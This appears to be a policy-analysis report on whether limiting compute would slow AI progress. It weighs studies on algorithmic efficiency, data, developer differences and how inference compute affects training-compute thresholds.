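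If the scale effect is strong, a hard limit on the size of training runs would be more effective than people have assumed, because many algorithmic gains would be unavailable below that limit. Forethought is more pessimistic about plans to let training runs grow while restricting algorithmic research, because a method whose advantage grows with compute becomes hard to overlook. With 2026 compute, even a badly built transformer would outperform an LSTM by so much that somebody would surely notice.

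### Did growing compute decide what researchers looked for?

Researchers usually calculate A as whatever growth in capability compute can't explain, which presupposes the equation E = A × C. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think the MIT results show "conclusively" that this equation is wrong. That is fair as regards the direction of the error, though the experiments leave its size wide open. As an extreme alternative they suggest

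$$E = \min(A, C) \times C$$

Better methods now help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If C stops growing, E rises until A catches up with C. E then stays at C², however much the methods improve.

In an appendix, they also interpret the same results in a way that is much less favourable to compute controls. Perhaps the methods that won were suited to large training runs because developers expected to do them. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed compute budget, or for methods that would need far more compute than anyone could test them with. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that incentives shape which technologies people develop. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers would have a strong incentive to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The historical value of s would then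 exaggerate how much a long freeze could achieve, although it might still be a good guide to the first year or two.

A footnote in the same paper offers some support for this. The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The target loss stayed the same throughout, and GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of the drop. The four refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested together on their small model gave a combined gain of only 1.33-fold. Some of the difference may come from better data, fuller use of the chips or an original run that wasn't very efficient, and Cunningham and colleagues don't break the figure down. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that methods barely improve unless training runs grow.

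Forethought raises a related doubt about projecting from the past. If each increase in scale makes new methods worth considering, freezing compute at the much larger budgets of the future might leave researchers with many methods still to explore. Algorithmic progress could then be fast during the freeze even if it depended on growing compute in the past.

### What a discovery costs

The other way compute can affect A is through experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 methods used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the main stage of training, on large amounts of text. He traced each method to the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP spent on every model the paper describes, including comparison runs, and noted the speed of the chips.

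The totals are small. The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Together, those chips had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for frontier training in 2024. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP. Most of these nine do the same arithmetic faster, so researchers can check them in a few steps without training a whole model, though the check sometimes requires a large cluster.

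Barnett then simulated a cap on the total FLOP a researcher may use and, separately, a cap on the hardware a researcher may own. A FLOP cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the methods, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight, and he doubts that export controls do much to slow a rival country's research into methods.

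If all the methods contribute equally and their gains multiply, losing half of them would still cut threefold yearly growth in A to about 1.7-fold. Barnett expects the real loss to be smaller, since researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that take little compute to test. Eight H100s is also far less than any large developer has, and a looser cap would rule out fewer methods.

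A fixed cap would also become tighter over time. The compute used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost no FLOP. If this trend continues, the median method would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they are 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Some of the growth may reflect habit rather than need, because people with bigger clusters tend to run bigger experiments, and the data can't separate the two.

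The published papers also omit failed ideas, follow-up work to confirm that a method holds at scale, and any findings that closed laboratories have kept private. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that never fed into a released model. A company would be unlikely to use that much compute on such work if a few chips were enough.

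### Can small experiments find large-scale methods?

Barnett finds that innovation needs little compute and Gundlach and colleagues find that it needs a great deal, largely because they measured different things. Barnett counts methods and asks how much compute each took to discover, while Gundlach and colleagues weight methods by how much compute they save and ask how that saving changes with scale. The transformer is consistent with both findings. Researchers could still have discovered it under Barnett's hardware cap, but if the same cap had applied to training, they would have got only a small part of its later benefit. Limits on experiments therefore seem to have little effect, while limits on training seem to have more effect than simple accounting implies.

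They do disagree about whether small experiments can show which methods will matter in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a method with a modest advantage at small scale is easy to dismiss, so limits on compute would hinder the discovery of methods as well as their use. The 2020 rule for allocating compute, from Kaplan and colleagues, is a good example. Later work traced its errors partly to the small models they had used, and correcting it took evidence from larger ones. The transformer fits the argument less well, because it was already several times better than an LSTM in models small enough to train in hours.

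In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed well-documented language models and sorted methods into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, helps only with a lot of compute. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. The team also measured several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Published estimates put the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold in large runs.

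Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to methods that need scale, but his own figures suggest a smaller share. If gains multiply, the 50-fold gain from those methods is about three quarters of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the 3.5-fold gain from other methods is the remaining quarter. His experiments also used only one size of model, so they can't show whether a gain grows with size, and his classification of methods rests mainly on the historical record. He acknowledges that nearly all of the scale-dependent methods his team found were the transformer and its derivatives, which makes the result hard to generalise.

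Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though there are now fewer training runs at frontier scale. Josephson replies that "small" now means something much larger at the leading companies. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small compared with a frontier training run, but it is far larger than anything a university can afford and probably large enough to show which methods will scale.

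The reply is plausible, but it concedes a fair amount, because if a few hundred chips are enough for discovery, a restriction has to reach well below the frontier to interfere with it. Josephson disagrees with Barnett and still expects export controls to slow the search for major new methods, while smaller improvements continue. DeepSeek-V3 gives some support to both views. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on faster H100s for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson observes that the methods behind this saving work best at scale, but a company short of the best chips developed or adopted all of these methods.

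### If experiments set the pace

Whitfill and colleagues go furthest in tying A to compute. Let h, c, a and x be the yearly growth rates, in logarithms, of the time horizon, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and experiment compute. The horizon depends on effective compute, so

$$h = \sigma\,(c + a)$$

where σ is the slope of about 0.45 that they measured in the Llama and Qwen models. In their equation for research, a settles at λ/β times x. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, then c and x both equal its growth rate, r, which gives

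$$h = \sigma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) r$$

Between 2019 and 2025, h and r were both roughly constant, so σ was too. If σ stays constant, halving r halves h.

The step from x to a is vulnerable. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models tests only whether σ is constant, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish their model from others with a constant σ. A model in which methods simply improve over time would fit the same years equally well, because everything was growing exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments drive A, and support for that assumption has to come from evidence like OpenAI's spending on experiments.

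Even on this assumption, A would keep growing during a freeze. If β is 1, for example, constant experiment compute adds the same absolute amount to A every year. If A had been tripling every year, it would grow about 2.1-fold in the first year of the freeze, and 4.3-fold over three years instead of 27-fold. The loss takes time to become severe, so a short pause would have a limited effect.

Adding researchers to the equation changes the result less than one might expect. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research at OpenAI, whose staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then removes about 45% of the growth in the horizon, so stopping it should remove about 90%. That would leave about a tenth of the pace, compared with the 46% that simple accounting suggests. This assumes that researchers can partly substitute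 for experiments, to a fixed degree, and a different assumption could change the result substantially.

The forecast uses estimates of OpenAI's past compute based on its tax filings and data from Epoch AI, with some guesswork about which chips the company had used and what it had paid. Estimates of future compute come from the company's spending projections, as reported in 2025. In the forecast, slower compute growth delays month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because OpenAI would reach easier milestones before its compute growth slows, and harder ones mostly afterwards. Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. If σ falls as compute grows, as the flattening at the top of the data may indicate, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

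The main version of their model treats chips as the only input to research, so adding AI systems as researchers could not raise A any faster without more compute. The model therefore rules out a rapid, software-only acceleration by assumption.

Their formula also assumes a fixed split of compute between training and experiments, but a developer short of chips could change that split. In 2025, Epoch AI expected compute growth to slow because each tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the model. It thought developers might still keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. A developer could respond to a restriction in the same way. Its next models would show little sign of a shortage. With less compute for experiments, though, it would miss some new methods, and the effect would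 appear a few years later.

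## How much do data, talent and technique matter beside compute?

The delay formulas put every improvement other than training compute into a single number, A. Critics object that A lumps together better data, more skilled researchers and private know-how, and that a developer short of chips may still have all of these. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from data, so they should model compute, algorithms and data separately. His best example compares two openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. They have almost the same design and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic text (written by another AI model), much of it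 mathematics, code and benchmark-style questions.

Some of the gain may therefore be narrower than it appears from benchmark scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still does better than newer models on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. He admits he is arguing from experience rather than measurement, and suggests an experiment that would train an old and a new model design on both old and new data, using the same compute each time.

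*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, describes an experiment much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two thirds of the gain.

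The two gains seem to overlap, though. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave only about 15-fold in total, or 1.57-fold a year. That yearly rate is well below the usual threefold estimate for A. The researchers expect larger runs to benefit more from many improvements but less from careful filtering, because a large network has capacity to spare for useless text. Many recipe changes are mainly meant to stop very large runs from failing, so they don't help at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The balance between data and recipes could therefore be quite different at the frontier. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data, material written by experts and reinforcement learning, which have produced much of the recent progress.

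### Can a developer buy data with compute?

Developers can, to some extent, use compute to improve their supply of data. They can run a classifier over billions of web pages to pick out the useful ones, have a model rewrite the rest more clearly, or generate new text. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, an opinion piece, claims that such work makes training six to nine times as efficient. One advocate's figure is weak evidence, but if it is even roughly right, a developer that loses chips also loses some of its data supply. The effect would be gradual, because a good dataset remains useful for later models.

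However, filtering is limited because a developer can select from a fixed stock of text only a limited number of times. Most of the text collections in the 2026 experiment were selected from the same web crawl. Synthetic text may extend the stock, but nobody outside the large companies has shown by how much.

Developers can buy other kinds of data. Millidge describes companies paying doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and building close copies of websites such as Airbnb for AI systems to practise on. He puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of this material, at around $1 billion each. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. Experts' time is scarce, and a company can't replace all of it with chips. But it needs chips to use what the experts produce, because a model learning from practice tasks has to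 attempt each one many times. Expert data and compute are therefore mostly complements. A developer with money but few chips can improve its data but may be unable to train on all of it.

Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved between early 2025 and early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than methods that need larger training runs do, which suggests that data is not just a by-product of compute.

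### Talent and private technique

Skilled researchers raise capability by choosing which experiments to run, working out why a training run is going wrong and knowing which published ideas to ignore. They are scarce, and developers cannot replace them with chips until AI systems can do this work. No study seems to have measured how much of a model's performance comes from the quality of its developer's staff. The research equation that Whitfill and his colleagues used for OpenAI includes labour, but they based its growth on headcount, which is a poor measure of skill.

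A comparison between developers gives indirect evidence. If two companies train models with the same compute at the same time and one model is much better, the difference must come from staff, data, undisclosed methods or luck. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

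$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_C \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after a correction for guessing. C is training compute, δ captures the efficiency that all developers gained by a given period, ν captures the lasting advantage of a given developer, and ε is whatever remains. The slope β_C came out at 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing any of the other terms by that slope converts it into compute:

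$$M = 10^{\delta/\beta_C}$$

For models released from mid-2024 onward, δ is 0.69 and M is 7.5. This means shared progress had made them as good as models from the first year of the data that used 7.5 times as much compute.

Mertens and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributes to the variation in scores using a Shapley decomposition, which Epoch AI had earlier applied to image classifiers. This method adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation. Shared progress and developer effects together account for about 21%, most of it from developer effects, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

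At the frontier, compute looks far more important. Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, the source of their summary figure of 80–90%. These percentages depend on where zero is set on a logarithmic scale, so the improvement from one model to the other is easier to interpret. On the equation's scale, the score rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

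These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The frontier comparison involves two models whose estimated compute differs 5,000-fold, which is far larger than the 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency. The full sample includes hundreds of models that developers adapted from somebody else's, and Mertens and colleagues usually gave each of these the training data count of the original. Many therefore have nearly the same recorded compute but different scores, so compute explains little of the difference between them. The one-third figure is therefore weak evidence of what a leading developer would lose if it had fewer chips.

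### How large are the differences between developers?

Nvidia has the largest developer effect. Its models perform as if they had 61 times the compute of models from small developers. Microsoft's effect is nearly as large. DeepSeek's is the smallest among the major developers at 2.3 times, about one twenty-seventh of Nvidia's.

Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After controlling for date and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the gap is 186-fold. Specialisation probably explains some of this, since a model tuned for one kind of work can look inefficient when tested on another. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse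 at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If companies with excellent staff still produce models this uneven, talent doesn't reliably make models more efficient.

Technique matters most for reaching levels of performance that others have already reached. Mertens and colleagues found that the least training compute a major developer used to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the drop. With smaller developers included, the drop was nearly 8,000-fold.

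Part of that saving comes from counting only the last step. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs, and the 10²¹·⁴ FLOP covers only that training. Anyone who already has the larger model does save this much, but someone starting from nothing would need the compute to train the larger model too. This makes Nvidia's 61-fold advantage seem due less to better research and more to having its own earlier models.

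### Does the frontier result survive better estimates of compute?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their leading models. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from LifeArchitect, a website run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson. Thompson (2026) says he infers a model's size from its price, the chips its developer owns, private information and its benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. This is partly circular, because if a high score leads him to estimate that a model is large, a regression on his estimates will show that large models score highly. He has been right at least once, when xAI confirmed his figure of three trillion parameters for Grok-3. But his ranges are wide, and the estimate of training compute multiplies an uncertain size by an uncertain amount of text.

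The sixteen models, out of 809, matter because they include GPT-4.5, on which the whole frontier comparison depends. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times less. Epoch AI's estimate also comes from benchmark scores, and when Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

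Information about the chips provides a more independent check. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running at their theoretical top speed for 165 days could not have performed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% of top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a fairly typical rate, the estimates imply roughly 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

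The table recalculates how much of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 came from compute. The third column uses the slope for all models, 0.79. The last column uses 0.47, which Mertens and colleagues found for the larger half of the major developers' models.

| Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share from compute, slope for all models | Share from compute, slope for larger models |
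|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Mertens and colleagues) | 5,000× | 115% | 68% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (middle of the chip estimate) | 380× | 80% | 47% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI, from benchmarks) | 80× | 59% | 35% |

These figures are rough because correcting the data would also change the slopes. Overestimating the compute of the largest models makes the slope for larger models too shallow, so the last column probably understates the role of compute.

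Mertens and colleagues were aware of the problem and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the final frontier model, and compute still made the largest contribution, 1.5. But the listed contributions add up to 1.2, not the stated total of 2.5, and the two models' scores imply a total of 1.8. The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, also looks wrong, because it is more than DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours could have supplied even at top speed.

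The likely cause is that Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of text. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each piece of text. The paper's figure matches a calculation with all 671 billion, whereas using the 37 billion gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that lower figure and the same slope, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement. The same mistake would make DeepSeek look far less efficient than it is, which may be why it ranks last among the major developers.

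In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill raises the further concern that developers choose how much to scale after seeing how good their methods are. If those with the best methods also train on the most data, a regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. The estimate can also be too high, because a developer with better methods may already be ahead and have no reason to scale. Whitfill simulated both cases with true algorithmic progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when unmeasured quality and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, since they depend on how much quality he assumed to be unmeasured.

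The developer terms in the equation from Mertens and colleagues remove a company's permanent advantages, which reduces the problem. They can't remove an advantage that changes over time or one that a company reserves for its largest model. If OpenAI assigns its best staff and data to its biggest training run, the equation attributes part of their contribution to compute.

The data also end just before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they lacked figures for the compute used in answering. When those models are included, frontier progress depends less on scale, though scale still contributes most. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a clear example of progress without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025)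 estimates that new post-training techniques could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI apparently used these techniques to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search, with less training compute overall.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI couldn't easily have pushed those techniques further at the time, because it lacked the post-training data and the compute or time for more experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So the new techniques replaced part of a training run, but the company still needed chips.

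Compute was therefore probably the largest single contributor to frontier progress up to early 2025, but the estimate of 80–90% is too high and too precise. This is still fairly encouraging for anyone hoping to slow the frontier, since a leading developer with fewer chips would lose its main source of improvement. It is much less encouraging for anyone trying to deny others a capability that already exists.

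### Does a compute advantage lose its value?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer with vastly more compute will eventually have little advantage. (This Thompson is Neil Thompson of MIT, who also worked on the study of 809 models.) They start from a scaling law for language models:

$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

L is again the loss, and C is now effective compute. No model can get below 1.7. If a leader always has k times the follower's effective compute, the difference between their losses is

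$$\Delta L = 1070\,C^{-0.155}\left(1 - k^{-0.155}\right)$$

where C is the follower's. A tenfold advantage always removes 30% of the loss that the follower could still eliminate. But as both developers grow, less of that loss remains. The tenfold advantage is worth 0.26 when the follower has 10²⁰ FLOP and only 0.03 when it has 10²⁶.

The paper assumes that the follower spends only $1,000 on each model while the leader's budget grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips, which improve 1.4-fold a year, and better methods, which improve 2.8-fold a year. Even so, the gap in loss between their models peaks after about three years and then narrows. The gap is 0.20 at the peak, when the leader spends about $70,000, and 0.09 after ten years, when the leader spends roughly $340 million. Under an older scaling law, the gap peaks at about ten years but still eventually closes.

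If loss were what mattered, limiting a rival to a tenth of one's own compute would achieve less every year, and capabilities would spread to people with very small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to keep frontier capabilities from becoming common. They also see a "governance window" in which only a few organisations have the strongest models and can work out safety procedures before everyone else catches up.

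A small difference in loss can matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps, and any mistake ruins the task, it can complete tasks of about 0.7/ε steps half the time. Halving ε doubles that length, however small ε already was. If ε falls in proportion to the removable loss, a model with a constant multiple of another's compute will keep the same proportional lead in task length, even as the gap in loss almost disappears. This fits the time-horizon data from Llama and Qwen, in which models with ten times the compute could do tasks a little under three times as long.

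Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. They still predict convergence, largely because the curve they fitted to benchmark scores levels off at 80%. With that ceiling, even the largest model would fail at least two thirds of five-step tasks. The ceiling reflects the models they had data for, and GPT-4.5 has since scored above it on a harder version of the same benchmark.

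The paper's own test for telling two models apart also makes the remaining gap look less trivial. The test measures how many tokens, or fragments of words, an ideal observer would need to see to be 95% sure which model predicts text better. At the peak gap of 0.20, the observer would need about 13 tokens. After ten years it would still need only about 30, though a human judge would need far more.

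Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that competition can also magnify small differences. A runner who is 1% faster wins most races, and an AI system playing against another can look for situations its opponent handles badly. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from practice or from their own synthetic data. The scaling law describes how closely a model can imitate a fixed body of human text, a limit that doesn't apply to a system that learns new skills by trial and error.

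The assumption that new methods help everyone equally is harder to defend. In experiments on LSTMs and transformers, also led by Gundlach, small training runs gained much less from a decade of progress than large ones did. If so, a developer with a fixed $1,000 budget would improve more slowly than 2.8-fold a year and fall further behind. According to the study of 809 models, some methods also stay within the company that found them.

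The evidence on actual gaps between models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best available models with those priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, and found that the cheaper models were catching up quickly. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap looked constant or growing, though they considered those data inconclusive. The price comparison shows what people can buy, but it doesn't show that a small developer could have built the cheap models. Large developers sell many of them and may have used far more compute to train them than any buyer could afford.

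## Does inference-time computing weaken control over training?

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI's charts showed that the model's scores on a hard mathematics exam rose with more reinforcement learning after pretraining and with more compute used on each answer. Neither improvement needed a larger pretraining run. Most compute-centric forecasts and legal thresholds are based on training compute, so they could become somewhat less useful if developers can raise capability after training.

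### How extra inference becomes capability

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering therefore does more computation on the question. Its earlier steps also become input for later ones, so it can split a problem into parts or detect a mistake and try again.

A developer can also sample many answers and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

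$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts give 99%. If the chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer program that comes with tests and hard for an essay.

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the extra compute well by strengthening habits that lead to correct answers, such as going back over earlier steps. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that an ordinary model of similar scale would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on three science and mathematics tests.

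### How much training can inference replace?

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied this trade-off before reasoning models existed. They estimated that a developer could save about a factor of ten in training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turned such estimates into a rule of thumb. Writing I for the factor by which inference per answer increases:

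$$\log_{10} C_{\text{equivalent}} = \log_{10} C + 0.7\,\log_{10} I$$

A tenfold increase in inference compute can then replace about a fivefold increase in training compute. The GATE setting described earlier treats inference as a weaker substitute, with a hundredfold increase needed to replace a tenfold increase in training.

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on the test GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

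Counting tokens also overstates the extra inference compute needed to offset less training compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the inference compute.

### Could a model below a threshold match one above it?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Ord argued that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could fall below both thresholds and still perform like one trained with 10²⁷, if it ran with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. A training threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, but in this case the danger also depends on how much compute people use to run them.

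The compute needed depends on how many questions the model has to answer. Suppose the smaller model has 10¹¹ parameters, which is about right for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. At the usual two FLOP per parameter per token, 10,000 times as much inference takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per question. The model could answer 500 million questions this way before using as much compute as a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. A company answering ten billion questions would use 20 times that much and would do better to train the larger model.

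Ord therefore expected the first problems to come from people using enormous amounts of inference on a small number of important tasks. Someone seeking information about biological weapons, for example, doesn't need to serve millions of customers. Capable reasoning models already exist below the EU threshold. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that pretraining one version of DeepSeek-R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

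The main obstacle is that, with many methods, performance reaches a plateau as inference compute increases. Ord acknowledged this, and that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. He thought developers were raising these plateaus quickly, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But those are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that o1-mini could have used the extra compute.

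Ord's position softened during the year. His original essay said that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says that inference scaling "complicates" those thresholds. Ord still expected models trained with a lot of compute to be the most capable, because they benefit from longer reasoning too. He suggested that regulators could set a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or test capabilities with a large inference budget.

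### Where the gains level off

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. He grouped runs by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with tokens, then flattened or fell, in models from every half-year he examined. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores stopped rising, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

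These curves mostly connect different models, so they can't show exactly what happens when one model gets more time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because they were released together and each can run at several levels of effort. The larger model used nine times as much training compute as the smaller one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which Ruiloba Portilla counts among the easier tests, the smaller model gained more.

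Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that extra inference helps a small model least on the problems where it is furthest behind larger models, although he concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks. If the dangerous tasks are also hard ones, this pattern would help training thresholds remain effective.

The data suggest that inference compute can substitute for about one order of magnitude of training compute. They don't support the three orders in Ord's example, although they can't rule them out. Ruiloba Portilla didn't study repeated sampling, which might produce larger gains on problems where a computer can check the answer. His benchmarks are mostly scientific and mathematical, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

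### When the inference goes into training

Ord reached different conclusions about developers who use extra inference to build the next model. They can let a model reason at length, then train a new model on its best answers so that it produces equally good ones without the long reasoning. They can then repeat the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. A network suggested moves, a search program used the network thousands of times to find better ones, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search program's choices. After 40 days, the network could play at a professional level without search. Nobody has shown that the method would take language models nearly as far. In his revision, Ord wrote that the lack of successful examples is a reason for caution.

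The main difference between using inference in deployment and using it in training is who pays for the compute. If a model has to reason for a long time whenever somebody uses it, whoever runs it pays again for each answer. A hundredfold increase in inference per answer means that the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Stolen or openly released models become less valuable, because whoever has them still needs the chips to run them. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give safety researchers time to study them before they spread. If the inference goes into training, the developer pays for it mostly once, and the finished model can be cheap to run.

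Compute used this way counts towards the EU threshold, but the resulting duties apply only when the developer puts the model on the market. A company could therefore greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. It could also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one that it sells. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If not, a threshold on single training runs would miss most of the compute used to make the product.

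Ruiloba Portilla finds this use of inference harder to dismiss, though his evidence is indirect. Relative to the Chinchilla rule, models have been shrinking by about 42% a year, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging his data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Generating training data is clearly getting cheaper, but this doesn't show that developers are running a self-improving cycle.

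### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at coding and search. Epoch AI's explanation depends on how little developers had been spending on post-training. Before reasoning models, pretraining usually took about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining and cost far less. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

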